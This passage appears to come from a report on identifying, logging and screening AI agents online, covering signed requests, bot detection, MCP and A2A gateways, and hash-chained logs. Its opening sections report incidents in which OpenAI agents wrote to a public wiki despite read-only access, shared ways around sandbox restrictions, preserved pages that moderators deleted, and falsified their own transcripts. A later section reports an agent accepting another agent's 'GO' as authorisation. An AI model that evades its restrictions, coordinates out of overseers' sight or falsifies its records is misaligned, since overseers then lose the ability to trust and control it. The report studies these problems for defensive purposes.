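Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Nearly all their data date from July 7 or later. Their transcripts account for a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main board. Agents also used other channels, which probably carried a small share of the messages.

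OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the messages and transcripts. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

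The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol because there was so much text. This OpenAI model had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes and was often biased toward the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. The account of the main events is fairly reliable because OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed them separately. The figures on motives and the claims that agents never did something are less reliable.

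### Message boards on the open internet

Other agents did something similar that spring on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents with 3,700 self-given names posted about 18,000 messages there, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The researchers who found the posts, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), think the agents had to look up information online and were meant to have read-only access to web pages. The agents found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions.

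The first successful post dates from May 24, according to the technology site tbreak. A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and on June 19 the agents noticed and started making backup copies, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst of edits in early July. The deletions show that somebody had seen the pages by June, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed until late August. The public did not learn what the pages were until the researchers came across them. OpenAI had known for weeks and had not disclosed it, according to Reuters' sources, cited by Techzine.

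The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was at first circumstantial. About half of the names suggested a connection with the company, and much of the traffic came through a cloud service that it uses. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. A company that screened only its internal services would have missed these messages because the board was on somebody else's website, but screening the traffic leaving its network might have caught them.

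Moltbook, a social network for agents that attracted wide attention early in 2026, is weaker evidence that agents coordinate without being asked, because people sent their agents there to talk and a reader cannot tell from a post whether the agent's owner asked for it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that users install a program that lets their agents join, and that the agents then post anything from jokes and technical tips to political messages against humans. One of the two most popular posts was titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge". Alarming language is a poor guide to danger, however. A screen that searched for threats would have flagged the manifesto but could have missed many of the messages behind the Hugging Face attack, which were technical questions, answers and results.

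The agents in the OpenAI cases may not be typical of those that customers use. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one model, which may be why they understood one another's cryptic messages so easily. Agents that come from competing companies and work for strangers might find this harder. The tests also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In the company's early experiments, its standard instructions and control software cut the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. But Wijk and colleagues also note reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. If millions of agents are running, even a rare behaviour will occur somewhere.

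After the news about the wiki, volunteers began looking for more boards. One gave his agent the names and phrases that the wiki agents had used and told it to search for them elsewhere. According to Axios, his group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed. On most of the new sites, the volunteers can read what the agents wrote but cannot tell who was running the agents.

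## Telling AI agents from people online

A screening system has to know that a sender is an AI agent before it can apply a rule for agents, and whose agent it is before it can trace a dangerous message to the person or organization it acts for. If the agent doesn't identify itself, the receiving site has to infer from the traffic that it is a machine. Self-identification gives stronger evidence, but only about agents whose operators choose to take part.

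### Names that anyone can type

The simplest way to identify a program is by the name it gives. A web request usually includes a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the visiting program, such as a version of Chrome or OpenAI's crawler GPTBot. A site can check this name against a list and refuse programs it does not want. It can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Both methods depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the program, because they can have it give Chrome's name or ignore robots.txt.

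Honest operators have trouble identifying their agents by name too. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drives an ordinary browser. The agent has to present itself as that browser so that pages display correctly, but its operator also wants sites to recognise it as an agent. Many operators therefore publish the network addresses from which their agents connect. But the address of a rented cloud server belongs to the cloud company, and little ties it to the operator renting the server. A password would be harder to fake, but an agent that might visit any site cannot agree on one with every site in advance.

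### Signed web requests

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote their draft for Web Bot Auth, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The group wants to replace typed names with cryptographic signatures. The draft dates from September 2026 and is not yet a standard, but it builds on one, HTTP Message Signatures, which defines how to sign a web request. The procedure has four steps:

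1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key will confirm.
2. The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
3. The agent signs its request with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the site, the address of the published key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
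4. The receiving site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.

The check can return "verified", "invalid", or, if the site cannot obtain the key, "unverified". The web address identifies the agent, so sites can still recognize it after the operator replaces an old key.

Suppose the university laboratory's purchasing agent runs on an AI company's service and signs its order for the DNA fragment. The supplier learns that the signer holds a key published by the AI company. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the request is authorised. The signatures that agents used during the Hugging Face attack had a similar limitation.

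A minimal signature covers the name of the site but not the page or the content, so somebody who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and they allow but do not require operators to sign more of the request. Patton (2025), also of Cloudflare, had warned that the signing method might not be secure enough for this use. He and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, which would make a copy useless on any other connection. The September draft works only at the level of the web request and does not tie signatures to connections.

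If a thief steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its web address, but sites may keep accepting signatures until their saved copies expire. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. That aim is reasonable for managing web traffic, but it leaves out the operators a screening system would most need to find.

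A website can identify a bot's operator without knowing the bot's purpose. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than a third of crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that combine purposes such as search and AI training. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an operator can state its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. The file makes agents with honest operators easier to manage, but its contents are still the operator's own claims.

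### How many agents identify themselves

Cloudflare identifies what it calls signed agents by their Web Bot Auth signatures, according to its *The age of agents*. Since April 2026 it has also published weekly data on how websites adopt standards for agents (Cloudflare, 2026). These data describe the websites, and a site may be ready to check signatures even if few of its visitors send them.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents on its own sites early that year, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent identified itself with a signature. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern did not take part in Web Bot Auth. The samples are small and products change quickly, but these results suggest that in the first half of 2026 a site could not expect even well-known agents to sign.

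Identification is patchy inside organisations as well. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6 percent ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and others let agents use an employee's credentials. Logs can't show which agent used a shared key, and they attribute an agent's actions to the employee whose credentials it used. Many organisations would have to fix this before they could screen even their own agents properly (scope 1).

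### Tying an agent to its principal

Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation of authority. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser to fetch a page, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

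Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things an identifier can name. In the laboratory case, it could name the model, which thousands of other customers also use; the agent, meaning that model with the laboratory's instructions and tools; the process currently running on a particular server; or the authority the laboratory has granted.

Mature technology exists for identifying running processes. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software in data centres, uses attestation, in which an issuer checks properties of a process and then gives it a short-lived certificate. The certificate shows that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection, but not what the process will do next. If hidden instructions in a web page hijack a purchasing agent, the agent's certificate remains valid.

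Many services handle delegated authority with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Otsuka and colleagues judge that it works well for one step, such as from the laboratory manager to the purchasing agent. But they found no deployed standard that can check a longer chain, such as when the purchasing agent hires a second company's agent to compare prices and that agent hires a third. MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, and A2A, the protocol that connects agents to one another, cannot check the whole chain either.

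### Why agents are hard to name

A passport works because its holder has one body and one continuous life. But Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that people can clone an AI agent, fork it into different versions or merge it with another. They want an identifier that would suit an agent whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Suppose the laboratory starts 50 copies of its purchasing agent to restock before the new term. If they share one identifier, the supplier cannot block one faulty copy without blocking the rest. If each copy has its own identifier and its own £1,000 budget, the laboratory may have accidentally authorised £50,000 of spending. A registry would have to record that the 50 agents have a common parent and share one budget.

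A week after an agent is forked, the two copies have different memories, and one may have read a malicious web page. The good record they built up as a single agent is then a poor guide to how that copy will behave. A merged agent might hold two sets of permissions that no principal meant to combine. An agent that runs for only a few milliseconds is gone before anyone can question it or revoke its credential, so an investigator has only the records. Hadfield and colleagues conclude that an identity system must track each agent's ancestry and authorisations over time.

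An agent can respond differently to the same input even if nobody copies or alters it. Otsuka and colleagues therefore argue that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, and that engineering alone will not solve this problem. Hadfield and colleagues are more optimistic and think that companies could begin with existing and proposed standards. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to hold somebody responsible for an agent, which requires less than preventing harm does. A court needs a reliable link to the principal, but it does not need to predict the agent's behaviour.

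### An accountable identifier that hides the principal

Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from an August 2026 workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry discussed infrastructure for agents. A principal first registers its agent with an independent registry. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, which ties the agent to a legally responsible person or company without naming them. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means that each party the agent deals with sees a different identifier, so two shops cannot track a customer by comparing records.

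The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which lists the models the agent uses, the tests those models have undergone, its provider and principal, and what it may do. Those who deal with the agent can ignore its identity, confirm that it has a valid identifier, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release them only through a legal process if the agent has caused harm.

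Requirements would be stricter for riskier actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The laboratory's agent might buy gloves without an identifier but have to show its authorisation before ordering DNA. Hadfield and colleagues also mention bank accounts and the rental of AI chips as cases for stricter checks.

The design suits investigation after the fact better than screening. Suppose several agents with the same principal each order a harmless part of something dangerous from a different supplier. Pairwise identifiers would prevent the suppliers from noticing the connection, and only the registry could link the orders. Doing so continuously would build a map of who deals with whom, which the design is meant to avoid, but waiting for a legal request after harm had occurred would be too late to prevent it. The registry might instead compare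 only high-risk orders, such as those for DNA. An agent could still look for a supplier that did not ask for an identifier, since checking is optional.

The trail must also lead to somebody who can be held responsible for the harm. Proposals in Argentina and Delaware would create companies that AI agents run, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might use legal personhood for agents to avoid liability.

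### Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

Sites rely on bot detection to spot agents without identifiers. One clue is the network address. Virginia, which has many data centres, accounts for 27 percent of bot traffic in the United States, according to the trade site PPC Land. But an agent on somebody's laptop uses that person's address, and some cloud services route their agents through household connections. Sites also set CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, two of the six agents passed every defence, including the CAPTCHAs.

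An agent that gets past a site's defences may still leave traces. Fayolle and colleagues trained a program to sort visits into people, individual agents and older automation tools, using different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Visits sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Technical details of how the encrypted connection opens | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Characteristics of the browser and device | 93.1% |
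| All of the above | 99.3% |

Agents in the cloud were the easiest to recognise, because each product tends to run on the same unusual set-up every time. Agents on a user's own machine looked more like the user. "Stealth" settings, which are supposed to make agents harder to detect, often made them easier to detect because they made the browser's characteristics inconsistent. The 99.3 percent score should be treated with caution, because all the human visits came from two of the researchers' own computers. The test shows that these agents had recognisable characteristics, but it doesn't show how often the program would misclassify members of the public.

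Wang and colleagues had a broader human sample and also measured behaviour. Seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. Each agent completed about 1,000 sessions, and the students completed 546 in total. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the screen as the students' did. Some agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once, and those that typed were much faster and more even than people.

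The researchers scored their classifier, FP-Agent, with F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.82 using browser characteristics alone, 0.999 using behaviour alone and 1.0 using both. When FP-Agent was tested on a task missing from its training data, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 using both. It can name only the seven agents it was trained on.

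FP-Agent needed about a minute of observation to approach its best combined score. An agent that posts one message and leaves may not stay that long. The method also has to observe visitors on a page, so it cannot help with agents that send requests directly to a database or payment system.

Commercial protection can lag well behind laboratory results. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, the controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. They think Manus was blocked because it identifies itself. If so, the controls worked fully only against the agent that disclosed the most about itself. Paid products may do better. Wang and colleagues expect future agents to imitate people more closely, which would weaken the behavioural evidence.

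### People who look like machines

In the main test by Wang and colleagues, FP-Agent almost never confused a student with an agent, but undergraduates who use their own computers are a narrow group. Many of the features that identify agents also occur in human behaviour. A person who navigates by keyboard may not move the pointer. Dictation software and password managers can fill a field without any typing. Some blind people use screen readers that jump from one element of a page to the next. A detector trained on students who used a mouse could misclassify any of these people as agents, and neither study measured how often that would happen.

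Network addresses can also mislead. Many people use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another computer, often in a data centre. A site that distrusts data-centre addresses may mistake these people for cloud agents. The reverse happened in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, when one of Cloudflare's tools let simple scraping programs through. The researchers think this was because the university's addresses had a good reputation.

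A low error rate can still affect many people. If a site has a million human visitors a day and misjudges one in a thousand, it treats 1,000 people a day as machines. An extra puzzle may delay them by a few seconds, if they can solve it, but a refused bank payment is far more serious. Fayolle and colleagues warn that several CAPTCHAs in a row may make a site much harder to use. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can burden people who have to prove they are not agents.

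### Proving that a device or a person is real

A site can also ask for proof that a visitor is using a genuine device. Fayolle and colleagues think future defences may rely more on hardware-backed signals such as Private Access Tokens, a form of device attestation. A phone contains a protected key, which it uses to show a trusted service that it is genuine. The service then arranges for the phone to receive a token, which the website can check without learning which phone it came from.

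This makes it more expensive to run thousands of fake devices. It does not show who is using a real device, so an agent in the browser of a genuine laptop might pass. The check might also reject people who use an old phone or a home-built operating system.

An issuer of proof-of-personhood credentials checks that each applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential, perhaps by examining a passport or scanning an iris. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. If each person can get only one, an operator with a thousand agents cannot easily use them to pose as a thousand independent people.

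But the holder can let an agent use the credential, so it shows only that a person is behind the account, not that a person wrote the message. If the credential completely hides the holder's identity, it also does not help an investigator find the agent's principal. Sites that required it would exclude people who lack documents or refuse a biometric scan. For screening, the credential is most useful against fake crowds and much less useful against one person who commands a few capable agents.

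### What encrypted traffic reveals

An internet provider or a company's security team may see an agent's traffic without being able to read it. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined how much such an observer could learn. They ran five combinations of agent software and model on 20 tasks, such as fixing code, answering questions, checking scientific claims and booking trains. Three of the tasks were malicious: writing attack code, trying to escape a sandbox and breaking into a deliberately vulnerable web application.

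The resulting dataset, Agent Network Traffic (ANT), contains 3,114 runs. For each run, the researchers recorded the encrypted traffic and the agent's own log on a shared timeline. An AI model then used the log to label each stage of the run, for example as a search or an attempted break-in, and the researchers sorted the labels into 47 groups. This let them compare what an outsider could observe with what the agent was doing at that moment.

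Li and colleagues tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis, eight of them on all three questions below. The methods could use the size, direction and timing of data packets, but not their content or network addresses. The right-hand column shows roughly what a program would score by always giving the most common answer.

| Question | Best accuracy | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
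| Was the run malicious? | 98.1% | 90.4% |
| Which of five kinds of work was it? | 72.7% | 33% |
| Which of 47 kinds of action was under way? | 46.2% | 25% |

Accuracy on the first question is misleading because only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious. Seven of the 13 methods missed more than half of the 20. Five of those seven raised no false alarms but caught only four to six malicious runs each. Another method, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless runs. But with only 20 malicious runs, each one changes a method's sensitivity by five percentage points.

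Results also depended on the kind of attack. Four of the methods caught nearly all the runs that involved breaking into a web application, which produces distinctive traffic. They caught none of the runs in which an agent wrote attack code or tried to escape a sandbox, because that traffic looked like ordinary programming. An observer of encrypted traffic might therefore notice an attack in progress but miss its preparation.

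The traffic between an agent and its model was especially informative. When Li and colleagues gave eight of the methods only this traffic, the methods' average accuracy in recognising the kind of work rose by 5.6 percentage points. An agent that runs an open-weight model on the same machine would not send this traffic over the network.

Every run in ANT came from an agent, so the dataset cannot show whether an observer could tell agents from people. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that recognised particular agents from encrypted traffic. They collected the ANT data under controlled conditions, and real networks may give different results. They also warn that attackers could use the same methods to infer what people are doing in private.

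### What a missing signature means

A valid signature is good evidence that a request came from the holder of a registered key, but a missing signature is not evidence that a person sent it. Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, and most web requests are unsigned.

Suppose that bots make a share *a* of all requests, that a share *s* of bot requests are signed, and that people never sign. The share of unsigned requests that come from bots is then *a*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *as*). Bots made 35.5 percent of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). (The figure of 57.4 percent for June counted only requests for web pages.) If half of those bot requests were signed, about 22 percent of the unsigned requests would still come from bots. If 90 percent were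 signed, the share would be about 5 percent.

Honest operators have a reason to sign their agents' requests, because sites may then admit the agents, while an operator who plans a crime has a reason not to. As more honest agents sign, unsigned traffic contains fewer bots, but a larger proportion of those bots may be dangerous. A site could refuse all unsigned requests, but it would then turn away nearly all its human visitors. Governments could make identification compulsory, as China's identity codes for agents and US disclosure bills begin to do, but unsigned messages would still be just as hard to attribute.

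### When a person sends what an agent wrote

Many messages have no single author. Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to write a complaint about a broken boiler, and the landlord accepts complaints through a form on a website. The complaint can reach the form in several ways:

| How the complaint reaches the form | What the website can observe |
|---|---|
| The agent submits it from its provider's cloud | Perhaps a signature, and the behaviour of a machine |
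| The agent fills in the form in the tenant's browser, and the tenant presses "send" | The tenant's device and address, text that appears without typing, and a human click |
| The tenant pastes in the agent's draft | The tenant's device and address, and pasted text |
| The tenant retypes the draft | The tenant's device and address, and human typing |

An AI system wrote the message in all four cases, so all four are AI-mediated communication. But a detector examining the last visit would correctly conclude that a person was at the keyboard. Pasted text is also ambiguous, since the tenant might have written the complaint in a word processor. The tests by Wang and colleagues do not show how a detector would classify the shared browser session, because in their study either an agent or a student did each task alone.

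Signatures do not show whether a person or an AI wrote a message either. Meunier and Major define the user as whoever directs the software, which may be a person or another system, and the signature belongs to the software. If the tenant took control of a remote browser that signs its requests and typed the complaint by hand, the signature would still be valid, even though no AI wrote any of the complaint.

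A rule for "messages from agents" therefore has to specify whether it means messages that an agent wrote, sent or decided to send. Responsibility is easier to assign, because the tenant is the principal in every row of the table. The landlord could require an identifier whenever software submits the form without a person's approval, and treat everything else as the tenant's own message. A screener would need a record of the drafting session to examine what the AI contributed. The AI company has that record, unless the model ran at home, in which case it is only on the tenant's computer.

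## Logging and blocking at the protocols agents use: MCP and A2A

A screening system has to identify what an agent is asking for as well as whose agent it is. Requests are easiest to identify when agents write them in a standard format, because one program can then read requests from many products. Two such formats, MCP for tools and A2A for work passed between agents, cover much of what agents do, and an organisation can screen both at a gateway.

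### What an MCP request contains

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chatbot or a purchasing program. A server offers tools, such as a database search or a payment function. For each server, the host runs a client that sends requests and receives replies. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the server can run on the same machine as the host or remotely.

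The client first requests the server's tool list, which gives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends a call with the tool's name and the inputs, known as arguments. The server sends back a result or an error. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call to "get_weather" with the argument "New York" returns the temperature and sky conditions.

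The full conversation stays with the host. MCP is designed to keep servers from reading all of it or seeing what other servers are doing. This protects users' privacy, but anyone who screens calls at the server sees a request without the reason for it. The reason is in the host's records, if the host keeps any.

A new version of MCP, released in July 2026, makes some kinds of screening easier. Requests to remote servers must now show the request type and tool name in headers, which are short labels outside the body of the message. A gateway can therefore apply a rule such as "no payments" without opening the body. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists an error for requests whose headers and body don't match, so a sender can't label a payment as a weather query. However, *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, by the security company Tigera, notes that the headers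 don't show who the caller is or whether the call should be allowed, and that they leave no record of the call.

The same version removed sessions. Before July, a remote server could issue an ID that the client had to repeat in every later request, which tied an agent's calls together. Each request is now self-contained, which makes large services easier to run, but an investigator needs another way to tell which calls belonged to the same job. The specification describes how to attach a trace ID, a number that stays the same throughout a job, but does not require one.

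### What an A2A exchange contains

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four main objects. An agent card is a file, usually public, that states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a piece of work with its own ID, history and current state. Messages between agents can contain text, files, links or structured data. An artifact is the finished product of a task. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

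An A2A task starts as submitted, then moves to working. It can pause while the agent waits for information or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A log of these states clearly outlines what happened and when.

Under A2A, an agent that delegates a task does not learn which tools, model or plan the other agent uses. This lets companies cooperate without exposing their internal systems, but a screener between the two agents sees only the assignment, the messages and the outcome.

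Even the visible traffic is hard to log completely. An agent may answer a simple request with a message instead of creating a task, so a log organised by task ID would miss the exchange. The result of a long task may arrive in a new web request to an address the client registered earlier, and a gateway that watched only the original connection would miss it. If a message links to a file instead of containing it, the gateway has to download the file too, or the log will show only where the file was.

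### One order through both protocols

Suppose the university laboratory's purchasing agent needs gloves and a DNA fragment, and the supplier has a sales agent of its own. The order could pass through both protocols as follows:

| Step | Protocol | What a log record would contain | Who could record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The purchasing agent checks the stockroom database | MCP | Agent, server, tool, items and quantities returned | University |
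| 2. It fetches the sales agent's card | A2A | Address and version of the card, result of any signature check | University |
| 3. It sends the order | A2A | Task ID, sender, receiver, text of the order | Both |
| 4. The sales agent has a tool check the DNA sequence | MCP | Task ID, tool, sequence, result | Supplier |
| 5. The task pauses until the laboratory manager authorises the DNA | A2A | Reason for the pause, who approved, time | Both |
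| 6. The sales agent returns a confirmation | A2A | Confirmation, final state of the task | Both |
| 7. The purchasing agent pays | MCP | Amount, recipient, approval, payment reference | University |

The university can't see step 4, the most important step for safety, and the supplier can't see what the purchasing agent found in the stockroom. To reconstruct the whole order, an investigator would need both organisations' logs and an ID that appears in both. A2A supplies a task ID for steps 3 to 6. But unless the supplier's software also attaches that ID, or a trace ID, to the MCP call in step 4, the sequence check will be hard to pick out from thousands of similar entries in the supplier's log.

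A2A's 2025 guidance for companies recommends that both sides log these IDs and pass the trace ID along. Ghumare reports that builders still complain about tracing requests. A request can pass from A2A through a gateway into MCP, and each layer produces its own records. The standard A2A software supports tracing only as an add-on.

Ambiguous names can also make a log unreliable. Two MCP servers may each offer a tool called "search", and servers' self-assigned names may not be unique either, so a record should include the server's address. Even a complete record would not settle who is liable if the fragment turned out to be dangerous. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action or whether somebody validly granted the authority.

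### How a gateway enforces a rule

A gateway that enforces rules does four things with each request:

1. It authenticates the caller by checking the agent's credential.
2. It reads the request, including the tool's name and, if the rule depends on them, the arguments.
3. It compares the request with a written policy.
4. It allows the request, delays it, asks a person or refuses it, and records the decision.

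Several languages exist for writing such policies. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Multi-Agent Policy Language (MAPL), which can specify which tools an agent may use, in what order, and what conditions must hold before and after each action. Programs called policy enforcement points stand between the agent and its tools and check every action before it takes effect.

The laboratory's policy might contain these rules, given here in plain English:

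| Rule | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must check the stockroom before it orders | £80 of gloves, after a stock check | Allow |
| Payment for DNA must wait for the supplier's sequence check | Payment for a fragment while the check is running | Delay |
| The manager must approve any order above £1,000 | A £4,000 microscope part | Ask the manager |
| The agent may buy only from approved suppliers | Gloves from an unknown shop | Refuse |

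The stockroom rule depends on what the agent did earlier. Because MCP no longer has sessions, the gateway must keep its own record of this. The rules about prices and suppliers depend on the arguments, which are normally in the body of the request. A server can also have chosen arguments copied into headers, but the specification warns against doing this with passwords or personal data, since every machine that relays the request can read the headers.

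The policy also needs a default for anything it does not mention. A server's tool list can change from one day to the next, so refusing unknown tools is safer than allowing them. The gateway also cannot allow a tool just because the server labels it as harmless, because the Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to distrust such labels unless they trust the server.

As Otsuka and colleagues describe MAPL enforcement, an action either goes ahead or does not. MCP and A2A also provide ways to wait for a person. An MCP server can reply that it needs more input, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company quoted in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), wants to use this to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data. In A2A, the agent can put the task into a state that means "waiting for authorisation".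 If the agent that receives this request is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.

The host controls the client, so a gateway that relies on the client's report cannot be sure that a person gave the approval. MCP's specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call but does not require it. A2A's rules are stricter in one respect, because the waiting state grants no permission by itself and an agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent treated a "GO" from another agent as authorisation. The university could avoid this by having the gateway contact the laboratory manager directly and ignore any approval that arrives through an agent.

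A gateway can also make up for weaknesses in the tools behind it. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April 2026 that an agent logged in to an MCP server could generally use every tool on it. The July specification lets a server show each caller only the tools that caller has permission to use, but does not require this. If the gateway checks each call separately, the laboratory's agent can read the stockroom database without being able to erase it.

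Another approach attaches the rules to the agent. Otsuka and colleagues describe agent behavioural contracts, which are formal lists of what an agent must and must not do. An issuer binds the contract to the agent's identity, and a breach triggers an automatic remedy or a shutdown. In principle the contract stays with the agent when it leaves the university's network, but it works only where a program enforces it.

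All these methods check observable actions, so an agent that follows every rule will pass, whatever it is trying to achieve. The gateway also records only what the agent asks a server to do, and the server may do something else. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a compromised MCP server for the email service Postmark that added a hidden recipient to outgoing emails, which sent copies to an attacker for an extended period before anybody noticed. A gateway between the agents and that server would have recorded ordinary emails.

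### Logs that reveal later changes

Someone who has caused harm, or failed to prevent it, may want to alter the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a piece of data. Even a tiny change in the data gives a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to find other data with the same one. Each record in the log includes the hash of the record before it. If *r*ₙ is the content of record number *n* and H is the hash function, the hash of that record is

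*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Suppose record 41 shows an order for £4,000, and somebody later changes the amount to £400. Record 41's hash no longer matches the copy in record 42. Updating that copy changes record 42's own hash, which then fails to match the copy in record 43, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting a record or swapping two of them also breaks the chain.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a system that keeps such a chain of changes to an AI model. They consider it computationally infeasible to alter a record without detection, but this is true only if someone other than the organisation running the log holds a later hash. Otherwise, the organisation can alter a record and recalculate every later hash in moments so that the log still looks consistent, or it can cut off the end of the log. The usual remedy is to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If the university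 sent its latest hash to a regulator every hour, it could rewrite no more than the past hour's records unnoticed.

A hash chain cannot prove that a record was true when the software wrote it. When OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, a hash chain would have preserved the false entries. A hash chain also doesn't reveal an event that the software never recorded, because the omission leaves no gap in the chain.

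The gateway can write the log, so that the agent has no access to it. The gateway can also run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip isolated from the rest of the machine, which can attest that the logging software is unmodified. But unmodified software still records whatever it receives, even if it is false. Where two organisations keep separate logs, investigators can compare them. If the university recorded an order for 5 fragments and the supplier recorded 50, at least one record is wrong. Investigators can make this comparison for the A2A steps in the laboratory's order, but not for step 4, which only the supplier could record.

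### How much storage a society's logs would need

Assume, for illustration, that the agents in a large country make 10 billion calls a day, or about 116,000 a second, and that the average call and its result take up 5 kilobytes, about two pages of plain text. Storing every call and result would take 50 terabytes a day.

A metadata log would be much smaller. One record might contain the time (8 bytes), a trace ID (16), sender and receiver identifiers (32 each), the tool name (20), the message size, decision and policy version (13 in total), a hash of the content (32) and a hash of the previous record (32). The total is 185 bytes, or roughly 200.

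| What the log keeps | Per call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 5 kilobytes | 50 terabytes | 18,250 terabytes |
| Metadata | 200 bytes | 2 terabytes | 730 terabytes |

If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month (also an assumption), storing a year of full messages would cost $365,000 a month, and storing a year of metadata about $15,000. Three copies of the full messages would cost about $1.1 million a month. A government or a large AI company could easily afford this.

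The result depends most on message size. Agents also exchange images and long documents, and if the average message were 500 kilobytes, a single copy of the full log would cost $36.5 million a month. In that case, an operator could keep metadata for every call and full messages only for a few days or for high-risk tools. After deleting a message, the operator could still use the hash of its content to check whether someone else's copy was genuine.

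Collecting usable records from thousands of organisations and protecting them is therefore harder than storing them. Even metadata are sensitive in this quantity. Otsuka and colleagues warn that a full record of when an organisation's agents presented their credentials, and to whom, amounts to a detailed map of what those agents do. Investigators need to see the same connections that privacy protection should hide, and the researchers found no framework that meets both needs.

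### Where the records are missing

MCP and A2A are voluntary, and their rules on logging are mostly recommendations. MCP requires servers to check inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it only recommends that clients log their use of tools and identify themselves in each request. A client that does neither can still follow the specification.

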